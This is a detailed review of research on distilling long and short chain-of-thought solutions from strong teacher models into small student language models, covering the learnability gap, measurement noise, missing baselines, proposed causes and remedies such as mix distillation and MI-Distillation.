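# The learnability gap: how well small language models learn from strong reasoning models

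## How the gap was measured, and what a second look found

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A "3B" model has three billion of them. Models of that size fit on a laptop, whereas the strongest ones need a data centre, so developers have good reason to transfer skills from large models to small ones. They usually do this by distillation.

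The procedure is simple. A strong model, the teacher, writes solutions to a set of problems with known answers. The developer discards every solution that ends in a wrong answer. A smaller model, the student, then trains on the rest by supervised fine-tuning: at each token of the teacher's solution, the training nudges the student's parameters so that the student becomes likelier to write that same token next. In symbols, it minimises

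−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, y the teacher's solution and p the probability that the student assigns to each token. The student sees nothing of the teacher except its text.

That text contains a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Short CoT is a concise worked solution, usually a few hundred tokens. Long CoT often runs to thousands, because the model checks its steps, backs out of dead ends and tries other routes. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, print both styles for one small problem, the sum of the odd divisors of 60. Condensed, the short version goes like this:

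> 60 = 2² × 3 × 5. An odd divisor cannot have 2 as a factor, so only the divisors of 15 count: 1, 3, 5 and 15. They add up to 24.

And the long one:

> I need all the divisors of 60 first, then the odd ones. Running through the exponents gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 12, 5, 10, 20, 15, 30, 60. Striking out the even ones leaves 1, 3, 5 and 15, which add up to 24. I can also leave out the factors of 2 and multiply, which gives the same result: (1 + 3)(1 + 5) = 24.

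In one mild example, a 3B student trained on long chain-of-thought was asked for the highest point on a circle. It found the answer (49), went back to the original equation, found 49 again, and then considered whether any point might be higher.

At the start of 2025, two papers reported strong results in competition mathematics after fine-tuning 32-billion-parameter models on small sets of long CoT solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1*, used 1,000 chosen solutions, and Ye and colleagues, in *LIMO*, used about 800. These results raised the expectation that around a thousand good long examples are enough to make a model reason at length. In February 2025, Li and colleagues reported results for smaller models.

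### The first measurement

The students were ten instruct models, which developers have already tuned to follow instructions. Six came from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5B to 32B) and four from Llama 3 (1B to 70B). The training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems with 7,500 in its training set. Two teachers of equal size wrote the solutions: QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, in long CoT, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in short CoT. The teachers belong to the same family, so the main difference between them is the style of their solutions.

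Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers solved, and trained each student for two passes through the data. In the smaller students they adjusted every parameter. In the largest they used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone. Each student then answered five mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the MATH test set, OlympiadBench, and two sets of American competition questions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. It answered each question once, by greedy decoding, always taking the likeliest next token, with room for about 16,000 tokens. A student's score P is the plain average of its five percentages, and the two gaps are differences between such scores:

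long CoT gap = P(long CoT) − P(short CoT)

large teacher gap = P(large teacher) − P(small teacher)

The second gap compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Neither teacher is a long-CoT model. A negative value means that the simpler training examples produced the better student. Li and colleagues called this shortfall in small students the small model learnability gap.

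| Student | Score after long CoT | Score after short CoT | Long CoT gap | Large teacher gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
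| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +4.3 |

In both families, the long CoT gap changes sign between 3B and the next size up. The large teacher gap has already turned slightly positive by 3B. So the claim that "models of 3B and below learn badly from strong teachers" holds better for long CoT solutions than for large teachers.

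In the last column, the positive gaps in the lower half of each family are unsurprising. They come from 7B, 14B and 32B students learning from a smaller 3B teacher, which nobody would do in practice.

### How much of this is noise

The five benchmarks count equally in the average but have very different numbers of questions. The question counts below come from *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), which later re-ran the experiment. AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.33 points on AIME and 0.67 points on the average, compared with 0.5 points on the average for one AMC question.

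| Benchmark | Questions | Effect of one question on the average | Qwen 3B, long CoT gap | Llama 3B, long CoT gap | Qwen 3B, large teacher gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.004 | −4.8 | −2.1 | −2.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.015 | −2.0 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 0.03 | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.67 | −6.7 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
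| Average | | | −3.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

One more correct AIME answer from the student trained on long CoT would therefore have erased the Llama 3B gap of −0.6. That average alone is not evidence of a real difference, although the same student did trail on all three of the larger benchmarks.

The evidence for a gap is stronger for Qwen 3B. Two AIME questions account for 1.3 points of its 3.1-point gap, but the student also lost a net 242 questions on MATH, 26 on GSM8K and 13 on OlympiadBench. The standard error of the difference between two MATH scores is roughly one point, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain a 4.8-point loss. The GSM8K and OlympiadBench losses would not be convincing by themselves. At 1.5B, the MATH loss is 10.7 points, which is large enough to be clear without this check.

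The +1.7 for long CoT at Qwen 7B is also weak evidence of an advantage. Two AIME questions account for 1.3 of it, and on MATH and GSM8K the scores from the two lessons were within 0.6 points of each other. The data fit no difference at 7B about as well as they fit an advantage for long CoT. At 32B the advantage is clear, with nine more questions right on AIME, nine more on AMC, and a score 13 points higher on OlympiadBench.

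The least certain result is that the large teacher gap turns positive for students as small as 3B. Qwen 3B's +0.3 comes from three AMC questions, and that student did worse on MATH with the large teacher. Llama 3B's +1.6 comes from three AMC questions and one AIME question. When Li and colleagues tried other pairs of teachers (Gemma 2 at 27B and 9B, Llama 3.1 at 70B and 8B), the gap stayed negative for the 0.5B and 1B students and positive for all students from 7B up, but its sign varied at 1.5B and 3B. There may well be a student size between 1B and 7B above which the large teacher works better, but these data cannot place it more exactly.

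These calculations don't account for variation between training runs, since each student was trained only once. Sampling several answers to each question at least reduces the effect of chance in a single greedy pass. In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 3B students on MATH problems, using the same short-CoT teacher and the later QwQ-32B as the long-CoT teacher. They sampled 16 answers to every AIME and AMC question and four to every question on five larger benchmarks, two of which (GPQA-Diamond and Minerva) include science questions.

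Qwen 3B averaged 37.8 after training on short CoT and 32.3 after long CoT, and it scored lower after long CoT on all seven benchmarks. Llama 3B averaged 30.7 and 27.7, and scored lower after long CoT on six of the seven. The Llama gap, which was one question in the first experiment, therefore looks real and larger in the second. But Lan and colleagues cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, half of what Li and colleagues allowed, and a tight limit most hurts models that write long answers. On MATH-500, a 500-question sample of MATH, they found short CoT ahead at 1.5B and 3B and long CoT marginally ahead at 7B, much as before.

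### The missing baseline

The comparisons so far are all between trained students and leave out the untrained baseline, the student's score before any distillation. In April 2026 Kajitsuka and colleagues added it. Using the training data and code that Li and colleagues had released, they trained the six Qwen2.5 students again on all four sets of solutions and gave the original models the same tests with the same prompt.

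In most configurations distillation had made the student worse.

For most of these students, the first experiment is better understood as comparing two models that both got worse, rather than two that both learned something. A long CoT gap of −3 then means that training on long solutions did three points more damage than training on short ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues call this "comparing degrees of degradation". Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy called mix distillation, which blends long and short solutions. Its gains need the same caution when they are measured against a damaged student.

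In the re-test, Kajitsuka and colleagues cut training texts at 8,192 tokens, where Li and colleagues report a limit of 16,384, so the longest solutions may have lost their endings. That cannot explain the general result, because only six of the 24 configurations (six students with four teachers each) involve long CoT. If most of the 24 got worse, many must have done so after training on short solutions that fit easily within either limit. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that recent instruct models already have strong reasoning skills, which fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions may disturb rather than extend, but they do not settle the mechanism.

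A separate experiment later in 2026 had similar results. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) used LoRA and three random seeds to train three students of 0.5B to 1B parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families. Each of the three teacher pairs had a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model, whose weights were also blended in steps to create intermediate teachers. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the students averaged 13.9% after training with the long-reasoning teachers and 24.3% with the short-answer ones, compared with 26.9% before training. Across all blends, the students fell below their untrained baseline at 41 of 54 points.

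The averages combine model families that responded differently to short CoT. After training on it, the Qwen and OLMo students scored below their baseline with every pair of teachers, while the Llama student scored above its baseline every time, once by only 0.3 points. Much of the loss after long CoT came from answers that hit the length limit before they finished. Still, repeated training runs make it clear that long CoT did much more harm to these very small students than short CoT, which on average did a little harm too.

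### What the filter removes

Kajitsuka and colleagues' second objection is to the rule that a problem enters the training set only if both teachers solve it. The rule gives both students the same problems, so any difference between them must come from how the teachers write. But it also removes the problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which are part of what makes that teacher useful, because they give the student more examples and harder ones. It removes few of the problems the weaker teacher solves, because the stronger one solves most of them too.

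Their own data suggest how large the handicap is. On a task that asks for the missing brackets in a sequence, a 72B teacher solved 90 training problems and a 14B teacher solved 49. The filter would keep only the 44 that both solved, removing about half of the large teacher's examples and a tenth of the small one's. Over 15 tasks, it removed 12.7% of the large teacher's data and 4.8% of the small teacher's, and their students' average accuracy fell by 3.6 and 1.8 points respectively.

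On the bracket task, the large teacher's students led by 18.5 points on average without the filter. With it, both teachers' students averaged about 20%. Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher helps mainly by supplying more data, and less by writing better explanations. That partly supports the original design, since filtering can test whether a small student can absorb a given kind of solution, though it is a poor way to choose a teacher. The objection also applies mostly to the large teacher gap. Over the same 15 tasks, the long-CoT and short-CoT teachers solved almost equal numbers of problems, and the filter removed about 7% of each teacher's solved problems.

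### Fifteen tasks outside mathematics

If distillation does not help these students at mathematics, it makes sense to look for a gap on tasks where it does help. Kajitsuka and colleagues turned to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles ranging from sorting words to tracking objects as people swap them. They tested teachers and untrained students with a few worked examples in each prompt, and kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average score beat the students' by more than 30 points, a threshold that none of the mathematics benchmarks meets.

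The students ranged from 0.5B to 7B parameters. Qwen2.5 models of 14B and 72B served as the small and large teachers, and the two 32B models from the first experiment served as the short-CoT and long-CoT teachers. Each teacher contributed every training problem it solved. Tasks were excluded if at least one student still ended up below its untrained baseline. This removed four tasks from the teacher-size comparison, leaving 11, and five from the CoT-length comparison, leaving 10.

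A task counted as showing the gap if the less capable teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes and this lead shrank or reversed at larger student sizes. The gap appeared on 8 of 11 tasks when comparing large with small teachers, 2 of 10 when comparing long with short CoT, and 1 of 5 when comparing the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 teachers.

Kajitsuka and colleagues say that their own results confirm the gap in some tasks and settings, but they claim that it does not consistently dominate and that a much stronger teacher usually outweighs it. Eight out of eleven is still a majority, and a reader could fairly take it as support for a gap in teacher size.

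The individual results are weak evidence because most tasks had 100 test questions and most configurations ran once. In the eight tasks that fitted the pattern, the small teacher's lead at 0.5B ranged from 2 to 26 points, while the standard error of such a difference is 5 to 7 points. Only three of the leads can be distinguished from chance, and neither of the two long CoT leads, of 8 and 11 points, is among them.

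The authors argue that noise should obscure a real gap rather than create a false one, because the pattern appears only when the weaker teacher gets better results. That seems too generous, since if two teachers are equally good for a 0.5B student, the weaker one will come out ahead about half the time. They repeated four tasks with three seeds each and found no robust gap. But they chose tasks that had either shown no gap or not benefited from distillation, so none of the eight positive results has been repeated.

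The 2 out of 10 result is also limited because the "long" solutions in the puzzle experiment were only somewhat longer than the short ones. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the long-CoT teacher's students wrote an average of 339 to 449 tokens per puzzle, depending on their size, compared with 235 to 299 for the short-CoT teacher's students. In the mathematics experiment, Li and colleagues report average answers of about 3,385 tokens after long CoT and 576 after short. The puzzles therefore hardly tested the case that caused trouble in mathematics, where a small student was trained on thousands of tokens of checking and backtracking.

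## Why long reasoning can make a small model worse

Researchers have proposed six explanations of why training on long solutions can make small student models worse at mathematics. Several could be true at once, and some describe successive stages of the same failure.

### Style before substance

A student can imitate the style of long reasoning before it learns to reason. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruct models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, on solutions by the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They identified reflective answers using a list of phrases, such as "double-check" and "think again", and the judgement of GPT-4o-mini. After training on 8,000 long examples, the Qwen students' share of reflective answers on MATH-500 rose from less than 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5B and 3B students, reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the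 rest.

Li and colleagues took answers from a 3B student trained on long CoT and checked how high the same model would have ranked each token before training. The tokens whose rank had changed most were mainly words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which set the tone of a solution.

Neither result shows that the students learned style at the expense of substance. Within a calculation, the next digit is almost fully determined, so even a student that had learned to reason well would differ from the untrained student mainly in its connecting words. Li and colleagues found the same kind of shift after training on a large teacher's ordinary solutions. The jump in reflection also occurred across the Qwen family, in both large and small students. Early imitation of style explains why the answers get longer, but not why longer answers are worse.

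### Errors that add up

A longer solution offers more chances to go wrong. If a student gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | All of 20 steps right | All of 120 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

The more reliable student leads by 16 points over 20 steps and by 59 points over 120 steps. A difference in reliability that has a modest effect on short solutions could therefore determine whether a long one succeeds.

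The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the student never corrects itself. If a student with 99% accuracy per step catches nine in ten of its own errors, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, which brings its accuracy over 120 steps back to 89%. Many steps in a long solution are also checks of earlier ones, and an error in a check doesn't always spoil the answer. Long reasoning can therefore help a student that checks its work reliably, which stronger students are more likely to do.

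To test the idea without the complications of real mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues randomly generated 400 arithmetic expressions. Each had 5 to 15 operations on numbers up to 100, with whole numbers at every stage. After training on 8,000 long examples, most students wrote much longer answers and got fewer right. The 7B Qwen student's accuracy fell by 30%, while its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. The 1B and 3B Llama students were exceptions, but they had scored below 20% before training.

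One of these problems shows how checking can fail:

(14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60

The untrained 3B Qwen model gave the correct answer, 11,440. After training on 8,000 long examples, the same model correctly reached 11,250, but then calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290. It rechecked the sum several times, made the same mistake and marked the step as correct. It then tried another method, made a new mistake that gave 11,340, and rejected that method as invalid. After more than 5,000 tokens, it answered 11,430. A 3B student model trained on 64,000 examples also checked its work repeatedly, but answered correctly.

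So the errors in that answer were far from independent, and redoing a step did little to protect against them. The other student's correct answer also suggests that length alone does not ruin a solution. The weakness of the arithmetic test is that training made the answers longer but may also have damaged the students' arithmetic. If it did, some of the extra length would be a result of that damage.

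### Answers that never finish

A student can also fail by never giving an answer. Li and colleagues describe a 3B student that, after long CoT training, repeated its thoughts without stopping. Kim and colleagues measured how often answers from their students of 1B and below hit the length limit. This happened to between 51% and 87% of answers with the long-reasoning teachers, depending on the student and the teacher, and to 4% to 22% with the short-answer teachers.

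These unfinished answers account for most of the accuracy lost to long CoT. Among completed answers, the students trained on long CoT did better than the students of the short-answer teachers in eight of the nine combinations of student and teacher pair. But this comparison is biased toward long CoT, because the students trained on it completed fewer and easier problems.

With a higher token limit, the students would probably have completed only some of their unfinished answers. The long training solutions averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, but the students' answers averaged up to 7,000, and between 14% and 80% of them ended in a loop. One 0.5B student, asked how many divisors 196 has, was still dividing 196 by one number after another when it reached the limit of 7,680 tokens.

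Kim and colleagues then looked for the long style in the students' weights. The students' LoRA add-ons could change the output of each weight matrix along at most 16 independent directions. Add-ons trained on teachers that still reasoned at length shared about five to eight of those directions. Kim and colleagues subtracted this shared part of the update, which they call a region, from the students trained on the long-reasoning teachers. They then tested those students again on the same 200 MATH-500 problems, without retraining them.

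| Student (average of nine combinations) | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on long reasoning | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Same, cut off early and made to answer | 1,076 | 16.0% |
| Same, shared region removed | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| Trained on short answers | 1,218 | 24.3% |
| Untrained | 813 | 26.9% |

Removing the region largely eliminated the long reasoning style. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared at least 90% less often, and the student that had reached the length limit on a question about the divisors of 196 now answered it correctly in 458 tokens. Cutting the reasoning off at the same length helped much less, so the length limit was only part of the problem.

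In the reverse experiment, Kim and colleagues added the region at double strength to students trained on short answers. Every student began to hesitate and reconsider, but on average they finished fewer than 5% of their answers. Adding the region seems to make a student start long reasoning without enabling it to finish.

No edit raised the students' mean accuracy above the untrained level. If long CoT had taught them useful mathematics along with a harmful style, removing the style might have raised accuracy above that level. But the region made up roughly half to 70% of the update by one measure of its size, so removing it may have undone most of the training. With two of the three teacher pairs, the edited students scored within 1.3 points of their untrained level. Removing random directions of the same total strength often worked nearly as well, which makes the region look less special.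 Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, may not produce such a region.

### Missing knowledge

Li and colleagues suspected that small student models have too little mathematical knowledge to learn well from a strong teacher. They compared the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a model of the same size specialised in mathematics. The specialised model had a much smaller long CoT gap and benefited more from a large teacher.

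This is good evidence that the gap depends on more than parameter count. It is weaker evidence about the role of knowledge, because specialist training also gives a model a lot of practice in writing worked solutions. Two other results suggest that such practice matters. Li and colleagues found a larger gap in base models than in instruct models, although the two share much of their knowledge because they share the same pretraining. A base model mainly lacks practice in answering questions, which includes ending an answer at the right point. In Luo and colleagues' arithmetic test, student models got worse at sums that require almost no mathematical knowledge.

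### A less coherent training signal

Lan and colleagues measured gradients, the changes to a student's parameters that would make a teacher's text more likely. They used long and short solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500, with Qwen students of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. In each attention layer, the part of a model that selects information from earlier tokens, they measured the gradients of four matrices.

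The gradient of a matrix is itself a matrix, and a standard method, singular value decomposition, splits it into independent directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The nuclear norm is the sum of these strengths, so it measures how hard the training example pushes on the matrix overall. The effective rank measures how many directions share that push:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

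The effective rank is 10 if ten directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The table shows how much each measure changed when long solutions replaced short ones.

| Attention matrix | Nuclear norm, 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Effective rank, 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | +0.20 | +0.38 | +0.88 | +0.32 | −2.32 | −2.22 |
| Key | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.65 | +0.28 | −0.29 | −1.98 |
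| Value | +0.08 | +0.47 | +1.28 | −1.97 | −4.17 | −4.73 |
| Output | +0.42 | +0.79 | +1.63 | −0.33 | −6.08 | −5.60 |

Long solutions produced stronger updates at every model size, and the difference grew as the student got larger. The training loss is averaged over tokens, so this is not simply because long solutions contain more of them. The effective rank gave mixed results at 1.5B and fell for all four matrices from 3B up. Lan and colleagues conclude that long reasoning gives a large enough student a strong, coherent update and a smaller student a weaker, more scattered one.

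The pattern does not quite match the students' scores. Most of the fall in effective rank had already happened at 3B, yet Lan and colleagues' 3B students did worse after long CoT than after short. A concentrated gradient also isn't necessarily a sign of good learning. If a long solution keeps repeating "wait" and "let me check", training on it could push the weights in the same few directions again and again and teach little except style. Lan and colleagues measured only the attention matrices and did not test whether making the gradients more or less concentrated would change what a student learns.

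### Too many updates

The remaining explanation is that training may involve too many updates, the adjustments made to the model after each batch of examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that these may move an instruct model too far from its carefully tuned starting point. In their experiments, a 7B student lost less accuracy on MATH-500 when larger batches meant fewer updates.

They present this as a first clue. The experiment cannot distinguish forgetting from a mismatch in style or a shift towards unfamiliar text. The student also learned from the ordinary solutions of large and small teachers, so the experiment helps explain why distillation hurts in general, but is weaker evidence about why long CoT hurts small students more.

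Luo and colleagues increased the batch size along with the amount of data, so each student received about 3,000 to 4,000 updates whether it had 8,000 examples or 220,000. Accuracy still depended heavily on the amount of data, so the number of updates cannot be the whole explanation. But the students with the least data trained on batches of 8, compared with 128 for the largest sets, and went through the same examples four times. Smaller batches make each update noisier, and many noisy updates on a small, repeated set of examples could still make a student worse.

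### What depends on size

The causes most closely tied to size are the student's accuracy at each step and its ability to detect a mistake. Knowledge usually increases with size too, although the mathematics specialist shows that training can supply some of the knowledge a small model lacks. These differences can explain why the same long solutions help a 32B student and hurt a 1.5B one. The gradients Lan and colleagues studied also change with size, but it is unknown whether they cause the gap.

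The number of updates, the batch size and the amount of data are part of the training set-up, so a developer can change them without changing the student. Unfinished answers result from both the tester's length limit and the student's getting stuck in a loop. Students of any size seem to imitate the style early in training, and the set-up partly determines whether training ends at that stage.

The effects of model size and training set-up are hard to separate in the existing results. Luo and colleagues' 14B student dropped from 50% to 45% after training on 8,000 long examples, then rose well above its starting point with more data, so a poor set-up can harm students far larger than 3B. Li and colleagues used LoRA only for their largest students, so some of the advantage of long CoT at that size may come from the training method. The training method cannot explain why the gap changed sign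 between 3B and 7B, because both sizes used full fine-tuning with the same settings.

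## Mix distillation and other ways to fit the lesson to the student

A strong teacher model's long solutions are very different from what a small student model would generate. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by mixing long solutions with short ones, choosing solutions that suit the student, rewriting solutions token by token, and retraining the teacher.

### Blending solutions

Li and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, mix distillation. In their Mix-Long version, the developer trains the student on a blend of correct solutions, with one part from a long-CoT teacher and four parts from a short-CoT teacher. Mix-Large uses one part from a large teacher and four parts from a small one. The reasoning is that a blend of mostly easy text is closer to the student's own way of writing, which should help the student learn from the harder part. The scores below are averages over the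 same five mathematics benchmarks as before.

| Training solutions | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long CoT | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short CoT | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Mix-Long | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| Large teacher | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Small teacher | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| Mix-Large | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Mix-Long beats short CoT by 2.5 points for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama, but three AMC questions account for 1.5 points of each lead. Qwen also gained 3.7 points on MATH, which is too large a gain to attribute to the choice of questions. Li and colleagues picked the one-to-four ratio because it gave Qwen 3B the best average on these same benchmarks, so the Qwen scores are probably slightly inflated.

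The Qwen student's answers averaged 1,249 tokens after Mix-Long, compared with 576 after short CoT and 3,385 after long CoT. Li and colleagues describe this as a balanced length, and they print one answer in which the student tries an alternative route, stops and gets the problem right. The average doesn't show that such answers were typical, because a student that wrote a fifth of its answers in the long style and the rest in the short one would have a similar average, about 1,140 tokens.

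The Mix-Large result is odd because blending solutions from two teachers took the Qwen student to almost 46, while solutions from either teacher alone took it to between 39 and 40. The two blends also led to nearly the same score, although their component solutions led to different scores when used separately.

### Ten times fewer updates

Kajitsuka and colleagues found a likely reason in the released code. The ordinary students updated their parameters after every 2 examples on each processor, while the students trained on blends updated theirs after every 20. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data were the same, so the students trained on blends received a tenth as many updates. With the 5,383 problems in the long-and-short set and the four processors that Li and colleagues list, that would be about 135 updates instead of 1,350. Kajitsuka and colleagues think the larger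 batch was meant to ensure that each update drew on both teachers.

This matters because fewer updates did less damage in their experiment with a 7B Qwen student, so a blend could look better than either of its components regardless of the data. When the batches were matched in the same experiment, the large teacher's solutions alone did as well as Mix-Large or better.

Testing a 7B student favors this objection, though. In the original experiment, Qwen 7B scored 6.6 points higher after learning from the large teacher than from the small one, so a blend with four parts from the small teacher was unlikely to help it much. The check also left out Mix-Long. The check shows that the published gains at 3B combine the effects of two causes, but not how much of those gains would remain in a fair comparison.

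### The same batch for every method

Lan and colleagues later ran that comparison with 3B-parameter models. They trained every student on MATH problems for three passes with a batch size of 32, or about 700 updates at most.

In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) proposed curriculum distillation as an alternative to a fixed blend. They observed that large reasoning models can solve hard problems compactly, without writing out all their reasoning. The student first learns to solve problems this way, then learns to write the reasoning out in a second stage of training.

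The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. The last row is Lan and colleagues' own method, MI-Distillation, where MI stands for model interpolation.

| Training method | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long CoT | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| Curriculum distillation | 34.1 | 26.5 |
| Mix-Long | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| Short CoT | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Mix-Large | 39.1 | 31.5 |
| MI-Distillation | 40.2 | 32.9 |

Here Mix-Long did worse than short CoT with both students, the opposite of the original result. Replacing a fifth of the short solutions with long ones lowered the Qwen student's score by 3.2 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 5.5. The long solutions may have made up much more than a fifth of the training text, however. On MATH-500 the long-CoT teacher averaged 3,133 tokens per solution and the short-CoT teacher 516. If the training solutions were about as long as these, the long ones supplied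 about 60% of the tokens in the blend. The tighter limit on answer length may also have lowered Mix-Long's scores.

Mix-Large beat short CoT by 1.3 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. But Lan and colleagues blended solutions from 32B and 14B instruct models, which are much closer in size than the original 72B and 3B pair. They didn't train a student on the 14B teacher's solutions alone, so the gain could come from that teacher rather than from the blending.

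Curriculum distillation did worse than short CoT with both students, and with Llama it also did worse than long CoT. Jiang and colleagues, however, report that their two-stage training clearly beat single-stage training on hard mathematics. The worse results come from a rival team's version of the method, so they are not the best evidence against it, but they do suggest that the curriculum is not a dependable fix for 3B students.

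Lan and colleagues give no scores for the untrained students, so even the 40.2 could be a smaller loss rather than a gain.

### Averaging two teachers

MI-Distillation has two parts. The first creates teachers whose style lies between long and short, by averaging the parameters of a reasoning model and an instruct model:

θ(λ) = λ · θ(instruct) + (1 − λ) · θ(reasoning)

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and λ runs from 0 (the reasoning model) to 1 (the instruct model). Averaging works because both 32B teachers were trained from the same pretrained model, so their parameters still correspond. Averaging requires access to the parameters, which rules out teachers available only through a paid service.

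One test problem involves 20 bacteria that double every three minutes for 15 minutes. The pure reasoning model gets 640 and then recalculates it several times. At λ = 0.4, the averaged model uses two methods, checks once and stops. At λ = 0.6 and above, it writes a tidy numbered solution, much like the instruct model's.

Lan and colleagues trained a separate pair of students on each teacher's solutions. Each teacher's accuracy is its average over the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and the students' scores are averages over the seven benchmarks.

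| λ | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's tokens per answer | Qwen 3B student | Llama 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reasoning) | 90.2 | 3,133 | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| 0.2 | 92.9 | 2,141 | 35.6 | 29.9 |
| 0.4 | 91.5 | 1,192 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| 0.6 | 87.9 | 612 | 39.1 | 32.7 |
| 0.8 | 85.3 | 575 | 39.2 | 32.5 |
| 1 (instruct) | 84.5 | 516 | 37.8 | 30.7 |

The best students learned from teachers that wrote only slightly more than the instruct model. The teacher at λ = 0.4 wrote more than twice as much and still produced better students than short CoT did. So 3B students seem able to learn from solutions of around a thousand tokens, and start to struggle somewhere beyond that length.

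The blended teachers that Kim, Jung and colleagues used mostly harmed students with 1B parameters or fewer, so averaged teachers may not help students that small.

### Choosing a solution for each problem

The second part of MI-Distillation picks one solution per problem. Five teachers, with λ from 0.2 to 1, each propose a solution, and Lan and colleagues discard the wrong ones. They then run the student over the remaining solutions, without training it, and record two numbers for each token:

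- Sᵢ = −log pᵢ, the token's surprisal, where pᵢ is the probability that the student assigns to it. Unlikely tokens have high surprisal.
- Uᵢ, the total probability of all the tokens that the student ranks above it. This is 0 for the student's first choice and close to 1 for a token far down the list.

The Sequential Learnable Surprisal Score, or SeqLSS, combines them:

SeqLSS = Σᵢ Sᵢ (1 − Uᵢ)^α / Σᵢ Sᵢ

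The solution with the highest score goes into the training set. The exponent α sets how heavily the score penalises tokens far down the student's list, and Lan and colleagues use α = 4.

For example, suppose a solution has only two tokens. The student ranks the first token highest and gives it a probability of 0.5, so S = 0.69 and U = 0. It gives the second a probability of 0.01, and the tokens ranked higher have a total probability of 0.9, so S = 4.61 and U = 0.9. The second token adds almost nothing to the numerator, since 0.1⁴ is 0.0001, but it adds 4.61 to the denominator. The score is 0.69 / 5.30, or about 0.13.

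Now suppose the second token has a probability of 0.2, with a total probability of 0.5 ranked above it. Its surprisal is 1.61 and its weight is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The score is then (0.69 + 0.10) / 2.30, or about 0.34, so the second solution would have the better score.

Lan and colleagues describe the score as a balance between how informative and how learnable a solution is, but the formula heavily favours learnability. If every token in a solution were the student's first choice, every U would be 0 and the score would reach its maximum of 1, even though the student would have little to learn from it. The chosen solutions are informative mainly because stronger models wrote them.

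Choosing by score added less than averaging the teachers did. For Qwen, the best single averaged teacher raised the student from 37.8 to 39.2, and SeqLSS raised it to 40.2. For Llama, SeqLSS added only 0.2 points to the best single teacher's 32.7. Lan and colleagues compared values of λ and α on the same benchmarks they report, so differences this small could easily come from tuning.

They also compared SeqLSS with other ways of choosing solutions from the same pool, using the Qwen student and the five larger benchmarks. Choosing by SeqLSS gave an average of 47.1, compared with 44.9 for perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable a text is to a model, and 44.0 for random choice. Choosing the solutions with the lowest SeqLSS gave 42.1, which is good evidence that SeqLSS measures something useful.

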